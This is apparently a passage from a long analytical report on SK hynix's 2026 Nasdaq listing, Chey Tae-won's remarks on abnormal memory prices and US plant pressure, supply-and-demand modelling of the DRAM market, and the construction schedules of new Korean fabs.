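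President Lee replied that tariffs would raise prices for Americans, according to EcomCrew's *U.S. Threatens 100% Tariffs on Korean and Taiwanese Chips*. The objection was reasonable. Samsung and SK hynix sell about two thirds of the world's DRAM by value, so American buyers could not easily have replaced them during a shortage.

On 9 July, the day before SK hynix's debut, Lutnick returned to the Micron site for another ceremony. He said he wanted Samsung and SK hynix to build plants in the United States, even if Micron's chief executive might not like it. He expected them to envy Micron and eventually follow it. Lutnick also confirmed that he was talking to both companies, without giving details, and said 40 to 50 percent of the world's chip production should return to the United States (권, 2026, *美 상무장관 "삼성전자·SK하이닉스도 미국서 메모리 더 만들어야*).

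Press accounts of the July speech mention no subsidy, deadline or new tariff threat, but the companies had not forgotten the threat made in January. *美에 메모리 공장 지어라” 압박에… 반도체 투자 딜레마 빠진 삼전닉스* (김, 2026) described them as caught between the cost of a US plant on top of their enormous plans at home and the risk of tariffs if they ignored Lutnick.

At the same event, Micron raised its planned US investment through 2035 from $200 billion to $250 billion. It aims to make 40 percent of its DRAM in the United States. Since Micron has about a fifth of the world market, that would be about 8 percent of the world's DRAM. Lutnick's target covers chips of all kinds, but the United States could not come close to it in memory without Samsung or SK hynix.

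Both companies already had large US projects, but neither project will make DRAM or NAND. Samsung was building a plant in Taylor, Texas, to make chips that other companies design, and SK hynix had its packaging plant in Indiana. Lee (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK face new pressure to expand investment in US* that observers thought Lutnick was asking for memory wafer fabs. An industry official told Lee that the companies could not realistically announce more US plants right after committing so much money to South Korea.

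China was another possible source of memory for American companies. Apple was reportedly asking the US government to let it use chips from CXMT and YMTC. Lutnick avoided a direct answer, saying only that protecting American companies and their intellectual property came first. If the government refused, American device makers would still depend on Micron and the two Korean companies for most of their DRAM.

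### Chey's statements on a US fab

Chey discussed a US fab twice on the day of the listing and made no commitment either time. He told CNBC his team was studying the possibility. He said a memory fab needs clean water, land, workers and a network of suppliers, but "if it's possible, then why not?" The Korea Times' *Nasdaq debut 'historical moment,' expects huge AI investment* (2026) reports him saying he was looking all over the world for the right place.

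He said much the same to Korean reporters after the opening ceremony in New York. 파이낸셜뉴스's *최태원 "반도체, 옛날같은 사이클로 안움직인다…공급 늘려야* (2026) quoted him as saying that the country did not matter if a site met the conditions, the most important being power, water and a large area of land. He did not choose the United States, and his position was close to the one he had taken in Tokyo a month earlier, when he had not ruled it out.

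Wang (2026) reported in *SK Group chair* on 13 July that Chey had also said SK Group was preparing a US investment plan that would far exceed the $35 billion he said it was already putting into the country. He had not disclosed the plan's size, timing or components. The $35 billion covers the whole group, and the Indiana packaging plant accounts for little more than a tenth of it. A larger plan would not necessarily include a fab. When Chey spoke on CNBC of investing "tens of billions of dollars" in AI, he meant data centres, technologies, start-ups and joint ventures as well as memory production.

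He was more definite about the need for more supply. He told the Korean reporters that customers asked him at every meeting when SK hynix would make more chips. He said AI companies might be able to keep paying high prices, but carmakers and consumer goods makers could not, and the market would shrink if they stopped buying.

### The claim that the memory cycle has ended

CNBC's interviewer asked Chey how investors could know they were not buying SK hynix shares at the peak. He answered that AI had changed the structure of demand. Memory sales used to depend on the number of people and devices, but AI agents and robots would need memory too, so demand could grow without that limit. He told the Korean reporters that the industry had clearly stopped moving in the same cycle as before, though he did not claim that the cycle had disappeared. He said prices still depended on supply and demand,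 and demand was growing much faster than makers could add supply.

One of his reasons was the amount of memory that language models need for the key-value cache (KV cache). A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it calculates sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it needs again for later tokens. The cache stores these numbers so that the model does not have to recalculate them. If a model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for every token, the cache takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token, or about 33 gigabytes for a task with 100,000 tokens. A person who runs ten such tasks at once needs ten caches, so demand for memory can grow much faster than the number of users.

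Systems can reduce the amount of memory this requires, however, by deleting a cache and recalculating it later, moving it to cheaper storage or compressing it. High memory prices make all three more attractive. Chey acknowledged that compression and other techniques would improve but expected the total amount of stored data to keep growing.

Even if he is right about that, growing demand does not prevent a glut. Suppose supply and demand are in balance after several years of 30 percent growth, and makers add another 30 percent of capacity for the next year. If demand grows by only 10 percent, supply will exceed demand by about 18 percent at the old price, even though demand is at a record. With the elasticity of 0.3 from the earlier examples, the price would have to fall by about 43 percent for buyers to take the whole supply.

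Chey gave the long time it takes to build a fab as a reason for the shortage. SK hynix's prospectus, dated the day before he spoke, lists it among the causes of past gluts. The prospectus's first risk factor describes the memory industry as "highly cyclical" and cites the company's net loss of 9.1 trillion won in 2023. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, SK hynix made a net profit of 40.3 trillion won.

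A company that sells shares in the United States can be sued for leaving out an important risk, so this warning does not show that SK hynix's managers expected a slump. But the prospectus also describes the boom as part of a cycle where the company has every reason to sound optimistic, in a list of its strengths that includes its ability to benefit from a "favorable market upcycle". The company claimed that its strength in HBM, server DRAM and data-centre drives reduced the risks of the cycle, which was a narrower claim than Chey's.

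Outside analysts were also doubtful. Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix’s Record US IPO Tests the AI Trade’s Hottest Corner* quoted the firm's analyst Yu, who expected memory makers to lose much of their pricing power, possibly leading to a downturn. Yu disagreed with investors, who were valuing these companies as if their profits had become permanently higher and steadier. He thought makers could raise prices so much only because supply was so short. Nick Einhorn of Renaissance Capital, which studies new listings, pointed out that SK hynix's sales had not even covered its production costs in 2023.

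The best evidence for a lasting change was the spread of long-term supply agreements. Price floors in some of them would protect only part of a maker's revenue if the market fell, and a customer with full warehouses might try to renegotiate. TrendForce expected no significant new capacity before the second half of 2028, so new fabs were unlikely to cause a glut before then. A downturn could come sooner if cloud companies paused their orders, as they did at the end of 2018.

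## What Chey said in Jeju and whether the argument holds

On Wednesday 15 July, five days after the Nasdaq listing, Chey told reporters on Jeju that memory prices were abnormal and had to fall. He spoke as chairman of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, at a press briefing during its annual forum. Most Korean reports appeared on Sunday 19 July, the day after the forum closed, and some confused that date with the date of the briefing. 유 (2026), in *최태원 "내년 반도체 수요 50% 이상 증가…공급 확대가 생존 전략*, put the briefing on 19 July, while Daum's *SK chief says U.S. plants are in the works* (2026) and economist.co.kr's *Chey Tae-won* give 15 July.

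### The briefing

"It may sound strange, but the current prices are abnormal," Chey said, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Choi Tae-won*, which spells his surname differently. His Korean word, *bijeongsang*, means "not normal" and does not imply wrongdoing. *Memory chip boss admits RAM prices are 'abnormally high'* (Morales, 2026) presented the remark to English readers as an admission. In the Korean reports it is closer to advice, as Chey wanted memory makers to accept lower margins, produce more and protect their market. ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, quoted him as saying that eating only the apples in front of you is not a strategy.

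Chey told reporters he was worried that demand would outgrow supply and push prices higher still. He did not offer a price cut or predict that prices would soon fall. He described the scramble among buyers as *abigyuhwan*, a word from Buddhist descriptions of hell that English reports translated as "chaos", though he wondered aloud whether the word was too strong.

Chey's remedy was to build plants wherever possible. SK hynix was already looking for sites, and he wanted to prioritise those where it could build fastest and on the largest scale. He named the United States alongside Yongin and Honam, the south-western region that the government favoured. He was no firmer about a US plant than he had been in New York, saying, "If it is possible, I think we should build."

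Reporters also asked about Lutnick's demand for more Korean plants in the United States. Chey replied that Lutnick had been like this since the early Trump administration, always asking how much a company would invest. The Korea Herald's *Chey Tae-won expects memory demand to far exceed supply through 2027* reported that SK hynix was examining US sites on their merits, not as a concession to US demands.

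Daum quoted Chey as listing "trade pressure" among the issues he had to weigh, which makes the denial less clear-cut. A tariff, like the price of electricity, would change the return on a US plant, so a company could consider it and still say it was judging the site on its merits. In Chey's favour, he had named much the same conditions for a foreign fab when he spoke in Tokyo a month before Lutnick's July speech, although Lutnick had first threatened tariffs in January.

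Chey's case for lower prices has five steps:

1. Dear memory raises the prices of phones and computers, which Chey called "chipflation".
2. People then buy fewer devices, and the market for memory shrinks.
3. High margins attract new competitors.
4. Governments start to press one another for chips.
5. Memory makers should therefore accept lower margins and build more plants, as fast as they can.

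### What "abnormal" can mean

Chey called memory prices abnormal but did not say whether he meant far above cost, above their long-term trend, or too high to last. The evidence for each is different.

Prices were far above cost, since SK hynix had an operating margin of 76 percent in the second quarter of 2026. They would still be far above cost if the full cost of new fabs were included, because the DRAM fab that the company approved in August will cost less than two months of its operating profit at the second-quarter rate.

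Memory prices were also far above trend. Each new production process fits more memory on a wafer, so the price of a given amount of memory has fallen over the decades, with interruptions. In 2026 even an ageing DDR4 chip cost far more than at its 2018 peak. But the trend is a good guide only if demand behaves as it used to, and Chey had just told reporters in New York that the industry no longer moved in the same cycle.

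The two statements are compatible if AI has permanently raised demand and supply will take time to catch up. Prices and SK hynix's margins would then stay high only until the new fabs open. That would matter to investors who had bought the new shares expecting these profits to last.

It is harder to say whether prices were too high to last. In March, Chey expected the shortage to continue for several years, according to The Korea Times' *SK chairman warns global memory shortage may last through 2030* (2026). If that forecast is right, prices could stay high for a long time, and the harm would come from customers who gave up buying.

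Jim Handy, who runs the American chip research firm Objective Analysis, expected cloud companies to slow their AI spending at some point, which would send memory prices back to 2024 levels (Lee, 2026, *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*). He said that if past cycles are a guide, gross margins could drop from above 80 percent to near zero within about two quarters.

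Those two predictions are consistent. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM had risen about fivefold by mid-2026, so a return to the earlier level would be a fall of roughly 80 percent. With an operating margin of 76 percent, SK hynix would make an operating loss if its prices fell by more than 76 percent and its costs stayed the same. However, Handy could not say when this would happen, which makes the forecast difficult to test.

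### Dear memory and a shrinking market

The chipflation step of the argument is mostly arithmetic. If a phone costs $300 to build, including $40 for memory, tripling the price of memory raises the cost to $380, an increase of 27 percent. The maker can raise the phone's price, fit less memory or accept a smaller profit, but makers of cheap phones have little profit to lose. Device prices did rise during 2026.

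The claim that the memory market then shrinks needs qualifying. As long as makers sell everything they produce, high prices change who buys memory but don't reduce the total amount sold. If a phone maker drops out, a cloud company buys its share, and the memory makers earn more from the same wafers. Total spending on memory rose sharply in the year before Chey spoke.

High prices can still shrink the market later, because buyers adapt. Device makers can design products that need less memory, programmers can write software that uses less of it, and people can keep their phones for another year. Some of these changes would outlast the shortage. The earlier examples use an elasticity of 0.3, which describes buyers who have had little time to adapt. Elasticity is probably higher over several years.

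A standard result in economics shows how much higher the long-run elasticity of demand would have to be for Chey's advice to raise profits. A single seller of all the world's memory would make the most profit at the price where its margin equals one divided by the elasticity. A margin of 76 percent matches an elasticity of about 1.3. The industry as a whole would therefore earn more from lower prices and larger volumes only if the long-run elasticity is above 1.3; otherwise it would give up profit. Counting the full cost of new fabs lowers the margin and so raises the threshold. With a margin of two thirds, for example, the threshold is 1.5.

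Chey gave no estimate of this kind, and his conclusion does not follow from the short-run behaviour of buyers. A better reason to worry about phone and PC makers is that relying on a few very large customers is risky. Handy estimated that Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI were spending about 40 percent of their revenue on capital investment. If these companies cut back, memory makers would need phone and PC makers again, and some of those would have learned to use less memory.

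### New competitors

Chey cited Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, as a possible newcomer because Musk wants to make chips in-house through a project called Terafab. This is weak evidence of new competition in memory, because a newcomer would need years to acquire the experience to make DRAM, and earlier slumps bankrupted even established makers.

Chey had warned that makers who kept raising prices would become "a target for backlash", and Musk's reaction is a better example of this. On 13 October Musk wrote on X that Micron had been reasonable about future memory prices, but that others had been "extortionate" and customers would not forget it. He did not name the others, but Lee (2026), in *Musk's criticism of Samsung, SK's memory chip pricing*, took him to mean Samsung and SK hynix.

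Another large customer also wanted its own chips. Later in July, Chey said on stage in San Francisco that the AI developer Anthropic had asked SK hynix for supplies to make them (King, 2026, *SK chair says Anthropic asked for supplies to make its own chips*). A company that designs its own AI processor competes with Nvidia but still has to buy memory, so it is a new customer for SK hynix.

The most important competitor, the Chinese DRAM maker CXMT, is already in the market, and it more than doubled its world market share between the second quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The whole market also grew, so CXMT's quarterly DRAM revenue rose from about $1.3 billion to about $17 billion. Hsiao (2026), in *Memory is becoming a national security priority, SK chair warns*, described CXMT as becoming a credible alternative to the market leaders.

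But high prices did not bring CXMT into the market. Handy dated its aggressive entry into DDR4 to 2023, when memory prices were near the bottom of a slump, and said this move helped drive the three large makers out of that product. The Chinese government directs and subsidises the expansion of CXMT and the NAND maker YMTC because it wants to depend less on foreign chips. A company with that support may keep growing at prices that would deter a private investor.

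The boom gave CXMT money and customers it would otherwise have struggled to get. More supply from South Korea would take some of those customers away, so Chey's remedy makes sense in that respect. But technology may limit CXMT more than price does. American pressure has kept EUV lithography machines out of China since 2019, which makes it hard for Chinese chipmakers to print the finest patterns.

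CXMT has announced a memory cell design called 4F² that could reduce its need for EUV. The name gives the cell's area, where F is the size of the smallest feature a factory can print. The usual DRAM cell takes up 6F², so the new design would fit 50 percent more cells into the same area without smaller features. CXMT also intends to make HBM.

고 (2026), in *중국이 쫓고 고객은 흔들린다···K반도체 생존법*, drew a different lesson from Musk's complaint. The column argued that Korean makers needed to keep their technological lead, because their power to set prices would weaken as Chinese makers caught up. Keeping that lead does not require lower prices, and high profits could help pay for it.

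### Pressure between governments

Reports disagree on whether governments were already pressing for memory. The Asia Business Daily quoted Chey as saying that governments around the world were lobbying alongside customers. Financial News' *Chey Tae-won* (2026) reported that companies were applying the pressure and that Chey thought it "highly likely" foreign governments would follow. The Korea Herald's opening said that governments had started to intervene, but in its direct quotation Chey places this in the near future, so he was probably making a forecast.

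Chey's argument was plausible. If a country's carmakers cannot get memory, its government has a reason to step in, and Chey called this a matter of economic security. Two South Korean companies make most of the world's DRAM, so other governments would know where to apply pressure. Lutnick was already campaigning over memory, although he was asking for plants in the United States, not a larger share of the chips on sale.

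Lower prices would do little to relieve this pressure during the shortage. A government that steps in for its carmakers wants chips delivered, and cutting prices would not increase the supply. More production would help, but a government worried about security may also want the plants at home, and a new fab in South Korea would not satisfy it.

Chey also feared geopolitical retaliation like that suffered by other Asian exporters, according to the Korea Herald. But the best-known case in this industry was a response to low prices, not high ones. In the 1980s the United States accused Japanese makers of selling memory too cheaply, and in 1987 it imposed 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. A Korean policy of accepting lower margins to gain market share would resemble Japan's fast, low-priced expansion, so it would carry its own political risk if the market turned.

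### Lower prices before there is more to sell

SK hynix could not have brought prices down much in July 2026 because it had nothing more to sell. Handy said that if one DRAM maker charged less than the others, it would "immediately sell out to the first bidder" and have nothing left for its other customers.

The buyer would also keep much of the benefit of a price cut. A trader who bought the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip at May's contract price of $20 and sold it at June's spot price of almost $36 would have made about $16. If a maker had cut the contract price to $15, the trader would have made about $21, and the trader's customers would have paid the same price.

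Handy went further and said that memory makers do not set their prices at all, because the market does. That is too strong, since the three large makers negotiate prices and quantities with each major customer. They can also refuse to sell to traders and put price ceilings in long-term agreements. Musk's post, if accurate, suggests that Micron was offering better terms than its rivals.

A maker with this much control could reserve some memory for phone makers and carmakers at a lower price. This would keep those customers in business, but the maker would give up the extra money a cloud company would have paid. The shortage would continue, because every reserved chip would leave one fewer for other buyers. None of the accounts of the Jeju briefing mentions such an offer from SK hynix.

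Four months earlier, in March, Chey had blamed the shortage on a lack of wafers and made a more specific promise that a plan to stabilise DRAM prices would follow soon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chey Tae-won* (2026). Contract prices kept rising steeply in the second quarter.

### Expanding while rivals hold back

Chey's advice to accept lower margins therefore applies mainly to the years after new fabs open. TrendForce's *SK Group Chairman Says Abnormal Memory Prices Should Fall* (2026) summarised Korean reports that he also named shortages of equipment and skilled workers as obstacles. He argued that memory makers should not restrict production to keep prices high, because a larger market would be worth more to them in the long run.

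When one memory maker expands, it lowers the price for every maker, including itself. A simple model can show when expanding still raises its profit. Suppose the industry sells 100 units at a price of 100. SK hynix sells 25 of them, and each costs 24 to make, which matches its 76 percent margin. A maker that expands raises its output by 20 percent, which adds five units for SK hynix and 15 for its rivals combined. The table shows SK hynix's profit before the cost of the new fab.

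| Who expands | Profit at an elasticity of 0.3 | Profit at an elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Only SK hynix | 1,830 | 2,137 |
| Only its rivals | 969 | 1,574 |
| Everyone | 914 | 1,780 |

At an elasticity of 0.3, SK hynix loses by expanding, whatever its rivals do. Its five extra units push the price down by 15 percent, and it loses more on its existing 25 units than it earns on the new ones. At an elasticity of 1, it gains by expanding whether or not its rivals expand. But every maker faces the same choice, and if all of them expand, SK hynix makes less profit than if none had, which is how past gluts came about.

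Fabs take years to build, so the higher, long-run elasticity is the better guide to the decision. On that basis, Chey was right that SK hynix should not hold back, particularly if it expected Samsung and Micron to build. The model does not support his broader claim that the whole industry would gain from lower margins. In the table, SK hynix is worse off when everyone expands, even at an elasticity of 1, and only a higher elasticity could reverse that.

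The model also explains why a small maker is the most dangerous rival. A small increase in output raises a maker's revenue only if its market share is lower than the elasticity. CXMT, with 9 percent of the market, would increase its revenue by expanding at either elasticity in the table, because other companies would bear most of the revenue loss from lower prices. If the three large makers all limited output to protect their margins, CXMT would have a strong incentive to fill the gap.

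Expansion is safer when demand is growing, because new output then keeps prices from rising but doesn't push them down. Continued growth in demand is also the assumption most likely to fail. Handy told Lee in October that supply would not catch up with demand before 2029, provided that AI investment kept growing as projected. But he also thought a slowdown was likely, because the cloud companies were not seeing a return on their spending. If SK hynix started a fab in 2026, it could open during either a shortage or a slowdown.

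### The demand figures for 2027

Chey based his argument for speed on a forecast that AI demand for memory would grow by at least 60 percent in 2027 and perhaps double. He said that AI already accounted for more than half of consumption, so total demand would grow by at least 50 to 60 percent, while supply would hardly grow.

The Korea Herald reported that the range of 60 to 100 percent was what customers had asked SK hynix for. In the Korean quotations from 유 and ETNews, Chey said only that there was such a forecast, without saying whose it was. The difference matters because customers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need, so requests made during a shortage probably overstate what they will use.

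The total follows from the other figures only if several conditions hold. Growth in total demand equals AI's share of demand times its growth rate, plus the non-AI share times the growth rate of non-AI demand. The table is based on an assumed AI share of 55 percent in 2026.

| Demand outside AI | AI grows 60% | AI grows 80% | AI grows 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 10% | 29% | 40% | 51% |
| Stays flat | 33% | 44% | 55% |
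| Grows 10% | 38% | 49% | 60% |

If demand outside AI stays flat, total demand grows by 33 to 55 percent. At the bottom of Chey's range, total demand would grow by 50 percent only if AI accounted for 83 percent of demand, or if demand outside AI grew by 38 percent. Under his own chipflation argument, demand for phones and computers would likely fall.

The Asia Business Daily reports that total demand would grow by at least 50 to 60 percent if AI demand doubled. The numbers probably come from AI's share of demand. If that share is 50 to 60 percent and other demand stays flat, doubling AI demand raises the total by exactly 50 to 60 percent. Chey's "at least" therefore seems to apply to the highest forecast for AI. With the lowest forecast, the same shares give total growth of 30 to 36 percent.

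This changes the outlook for prices. Suppose supply grows by 15 percent and the elasticity is 0.3. If demand at current prices grows by 33 percent, prices have to rise to about 1.6 times their current level to balance the market. If demand grows by 55 percent, they have to rise to 2.7 times their current level. Chey was right about the direction in both cases, but the shortage would be far worse in the second.

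His claim that "no company has meaningful new capacity coming online next year" was also slightly too strong. It was fair as a description of new fabs. SK hynix had moved the opening of its first clean room at Yongin forward to February 2027, but chips would follow only months later. Output can still grow, though, as existing fabs move to newer processes, and TrendForce expected 15 to 20 percent more server memory modules in 2027.

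Others also forecast that the shortage would continue. Kwak, SK hynix's chief executive, expected 2027 to bring the worst memory shortage ever, according to a Reuters report that TrendForce cited, though like Chey he was speaking for a company that sells memory. In April, Nikkei Asia and other media projected that makers would meet only about 60 percent of DRAM demand by the end of 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Supply Expected to Meet Only 60% of Demand Through Next Year*. The resulting shortfall of about 40 percent is close to the figure of just under 40 percent implied by a fivefold price increase and an assumed elasticity of 0.3.

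### Chey's interests

Chey had several reasons to say what he did, whether or not he believed it. SK hynix had just sold new shares in New York, and investors were nervous about memory. In the first two days of July, Micron's shares had fallen 15.5 percent and those of the storage maker Sandisk 23.3 percent, according to Axios' *Why the memory chip boom is a problem* (2026). Chey's forecast of an even larger shortage in 2027 was good news for his new shareholders, though his call for lower prices did not obviously help them.

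SK hynix's shares in Seoul fell 11.5 percent on Thursday 16 July. Chey's remarks about abnormal prices probably did not cause the fall, since most reports of them came out three days later. On Friday he told the forum that holding the shares was a good way to preserve wealth, because memory's value would "trend upward over time", according to The Korea Times' *SK chief says SK hynix shares likely to trend upward* (2026). This is consistent with his call for lower prices only if SK hynix sells enough additional memory to increase its profits despite lower margins. Starting from a margin of 76 percent, it would have to sell about 65 percent more after a 30 percent price cut to earn the same profit.

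As head of the business chamber, Chey also wanted help from the South Korean government. At the same briefing, he supported exemptions from the 52-hour work week, asked for more power stations, and said the authorities were responsible for providing infrastructure for new plants. Yongin still lacked water and electricity. He strengthened the case for all these requests by calling fast construction the "lifeline" of the country's chip industry.

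SK hynix's profits had also become a political problem at home. Before anyone expected profits on this scale, the company had agreed with its unions to pay 10 percent of operating profit as bonuses. Daum calculated that a worker earning 100 million won a year would receive another 150 million as a bonus, and shareholders objected. The labour ministry had proposed distributing excess profits from AI, which Chey said he did not fully understand. A public call for lower prices could make the company look less greedy to these critics and to its customers.

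SK hynix had no spare memory to sell, so it gave up no revenue by saying that prices should fall. Chey's commitment to the argument would show in how much the company spends on new fabs and whether it keeps building after prices begin to fall.

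## New plants in South Korea and the years they take

On 7 August 2026, three weeks after Chey called for plants wherever possible, SK hynix's board approved 54.3 trillion won (about $38 billion) for two new fabs in South Korea. Neither will produce chips before 2029. Until then, the company's new capacity has to come from two fabs it first approved in 2024. M15X, in the central city of Cheongju, was already running, and the other, at Yongin, was under construction.

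### Long-range plans and approved money

The plans the government and companies announced that summer were far larger than the August decision and much less certain. On 29 June President Lee presented three regional projects worth 1,558 trillion won. Theresia's *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (2026) reported that 800 trillion of this would go into four memory fabs in Honam. Samsung and SK hynix would build two each. Caixin Global's *South Korea Bets on Chips and AI in Sweeping Industrial Push* (2026) noted that 800 trillion won is more than the government's budget for 2026.

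SK hynix's half of the Honam money is part of the company's own 1,100 trillion won plan, which *SK hynix to Invest 1,100 Trillion Won* (Song, 2026) breaks down by site. Kwak, the chief executive, explained the Cheongju part on 2 July. It totals 100 trillion won, with 80 trillion for a NAND fab called M17 and 20 trillion for P&T7, a packaging plant due at the end of 2027 (Song, 2026, *SK hynix's Kwak No-jeong*). The table compares the plan with the money the board had approved by August, using Digital Today's figures for the older projects.

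| SK hynix site | Long-range plan (trillion won) | Approved by the board (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Yongin | 600 | 66 (Y1: 31, Y2: 35.2) |
| Cheongju | 100 | 38 (M17: 19.1, P&T7: 19) |
| South-west (Honam) | 400 | none reported |
| Total | 1,100 | 104 |

The board had thus approved less than a tenth of the plan. It had also approved 20 trillion won for M15X in 2024, before the plan existed. SK hynix expected to invest a little under 50 trillion won in 2026. At that rate, investing 1,100 trillion won would take more than twenty years.

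The approved sums seem to pay mostly for buildings. SK hynix said in February that its 31 trillion won for Y1, the first Yongin fab, did not include the cost of installing equipment. For M17, the board approved less than a quarter of the 80 trillion won that Kwak had announced, and equipment probably makes up most of the rest.

Long-range totals also change easily. In April 2024 SK hynix planned to spend 120 trillion won on Yongin, a fifth of the 2026 figure. It has attributed part of the increase to inflation and to a new rule that lets it build up to 1.4 times as much floor space on the same land. SK hynix says it will spend in phases and adjust the amounts to the market. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a draft share prospectus, warns that the company may delay or drop announced projects.

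Samsung's plan is larger but no firmer. Its *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026), a notice to investors, gives a total of 2,450 trillion won up to 2040, including about 2,100 trillion for chips. Samsung left the date of the board's decision blank in the notice.

### The airfield at Gwangju

Honam has little heavy industry, and the government wants to spread investment beyond the Seoul area, according to Kim's *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants*. In June SK hynix had not chosen a site there. Samsung's chairman had named the city of Gwangju as a candidate, according to Herald Business, and by mid-July Financial News was describing the area around Gwangju's military airfield as the site of the new cluster.

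Critics complained that the government had picked the location for the companies. Chey replied on Jeju that SK was still checking the conditions but had found no other place in South Korea that met them all. He said the national and local governments had to provide the infrastructure, and that SK would build there if they did it well.

The president's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, wants the Honam fabs finished within Lee's term, which ends in June 2030. He cited Kumamoto, Japan, where TSMC built a fab in under two years. The schedule looks very tight. For Y2, its second Yongin fab, SK hynix allows 34 months from board approval to the first clean room, on land where it is already building. At that pace, it would have to approve a Honam fab by August 2027, with the land ready, to open even one clean room by June 2030. Building on the airfield itself would require moving the air base first.

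### From board approval to chips on sale

A new fab goes through six stages before it adds much to supply. The durations below come from SK hynix's own recent projects.

1. **Land, power and water.** A fab needs permits, a very large electricity supply and a steady flow of purified water. This stage can take longer than all the others together. SK hynix chose Yongin in 2019 and started building its first fab there in February 2025.
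2. **Preparation.** Between the board's approval and the start of construction, the company finishes the design and hires contractors. This took seven months for Y1. SK hynix has allowed six for M17 and eleven for Y2.
3. **Shell and first clean room.** Builders put up the frame and outer walls, then fit out one hall with filtered air, pipes and power. SK hynix's schedules allow 22 to 24 months.
4. **Machines.** Technicians bring in hundreds of machines, connect them to gas, water and electricity, and adjust them. M15X opened its clean room in October 2025 and started its first wafers in the first quarter of 2026, three to five months later.
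5. **Test runs.** Once the first wafers come out, about three months later, large customers test samples before they order in volume.
6. **Rising yield.** Yield is the share of chips that work. It is low at first, and engineers raise it by tracing faults back to particular steps while the company installs more machines. M15X needed most of 2026 to reach full capacity, which SK hynix expected by the end of the year.

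M15X shows how fast SK hynix can get a plant running in good conditions. The company approved it in April 2024 and should have it at full capacity 32 months later. The project ran ahead of its original timetable, which had mass production starting in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Invests 103 Trillion Won Over 5 Years*. But M15X extends an existing fab, so the first stage was largely complete before the board voted.

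Land and utilities also explain why M17, the smaller of the two fabs approved on the same day in August, will open first. It will stand beside three working NAND fabs in Cheongju, where power and water are mostly in place. According to Song (2026), in *SK hynix to Invest 54 Trillion Won in Yongin and Cheongju*, construction starts in February 2027, the first clean room opens in December 2028, and spending runs to April 2031. Y2 will have 1.13 million square metres of floor space, compared with M17's 680,000. Its construction starts in July 2027, its first clean room opens in June 2029, and spending runs to October 2031. Evertiq's *SK hynix invests $38 billion in chip plants in South Korea* (2026) adds that Y2 will make HBM and other new types of DRAM.

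### Supply in 2027, 2028 and 2029

The last column of the table is an estimate. It adds six to eight months to the date the first clean room opens, made up of three to five months for the machines and three for the first wafers. For M15X, it adds three months to the actual start date.

| Fab | Product | Board approval | First clean room | First finished wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju | DRAM, including HBM | April 2024 | October 2025 | second quarter of 2026 |
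| Y1, Yongin | DRAM | July 2024 and February 2026 | February 2027 | August to October 2027 |
| M17, Cheongju | NAND | August 2026 | December 2028 | June to August 2029 |
| Y2, Yongin | DRAM, including HBM | August 2026 | June 2029 | December 2029 to February 2030 |

In 2027 most of SK hynix's additional wafers will come from M15X. At full capacity it raises the company's output from 550,000 to 630,000 wafers a month, or by about 15 percent, according to Money Today's *Super Psy-riding semiconductor industry now in a 'race against time'* (2026). Y1 will add very little that year. SK hynix moved the opening of Y1's first clean room from May to February 2027, but the first machines it ordered are enough for only about 20,000 wafers a month, according to Wang's *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (2026). If they produce finished wafers for the last four months of 2027,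 they will add about 1 percent to the company's output for the year. Chey left out M15X when he said that nobody had meaningful new capacity coming in 2027.

Y1 matters more from 2028. It will have six clean rooms in two buildings, each able to process about 60,000 wafers a month. One full clean room would add almost 10 percent to the company's capacity, and all six would add 57 percent. Yu, the Morningstar analyst, expected an increase of roughly 60 percent by 2030. The second building is about a year behind the first. Its groundwork began in April 2026, and work on the main structure was due to start in August, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix to Begin Construction of Phase 2 of Yongin Fab 1*. If it takes as long as the first, its clean rooms will start to open around the spring of 2028.

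In 2029 M17 will add its first NAND, while additional DRAM will still come from Y1. Y2 is unlikely to affect prices before 2030.

Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix files to raise up to $29 billion in Nasdaq listing* concluded that none of the projects the share sale paid for, which include Y1, would produce memory in time to ease the shortage. But according to Nam's (2026) *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, SK hynix expected in October that the shortage would continue through 2030. If it does, Y1 will have two or three years to help.

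### Water, power and safety at Yongin

SK hynix now plans to build all four Yongin fabs by 2033, twelve years earlier than before. 권 reported in November that this goal covers only the first clean room of the fourth fab, and that the other clean rooms and most of the machines would follow later as demand required. Even so, Chey told reporters on Jeju that people inside the company did not think they could easily handle the faster schedule. He cited the lack of water and power at Yongin and the risk of serious accidents as limits.

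Three weeks later, SK hynix said that the first phase of power and water works, which Y2 needs to operate, was 99 percent complete. Both statements can be true if Chey meant the whole cluster. The first two fabs seem to have what they need, and the problem is likely to come with the third and fourth, which the new schedule brings forward the most. Wang (2026) reported in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* that the company had warned in June that even the faster timetable would not meet the demand it expected from AI.

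The safety limit is harder to measure. ETNews reported that by mid-November contractors had finished the frame of Y1, which is as tall as a 50-storey block of flats, and that about 20,000 people were working on the site every day of the week. Building several fabs at once would require more such crews, and tired or inexperienced workers have more accidents. A fatal accident can stop a site for weeks, and South Korean law can hold executives criminally responsible for deaths at work.

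Running fabs next to building sites adds risks. In June 2026 a fire at Cheongju released toxic fluorine gas between the M15 fab and its extension M15X, and at least seven people went to the plant's clinic. Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You* noted that the prospectus did not mention the fire. The fire is only weak evidence about construction safety, since it happened at a working plant.

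### Omdia's 19 percent and Chey's 50 to 60 percent

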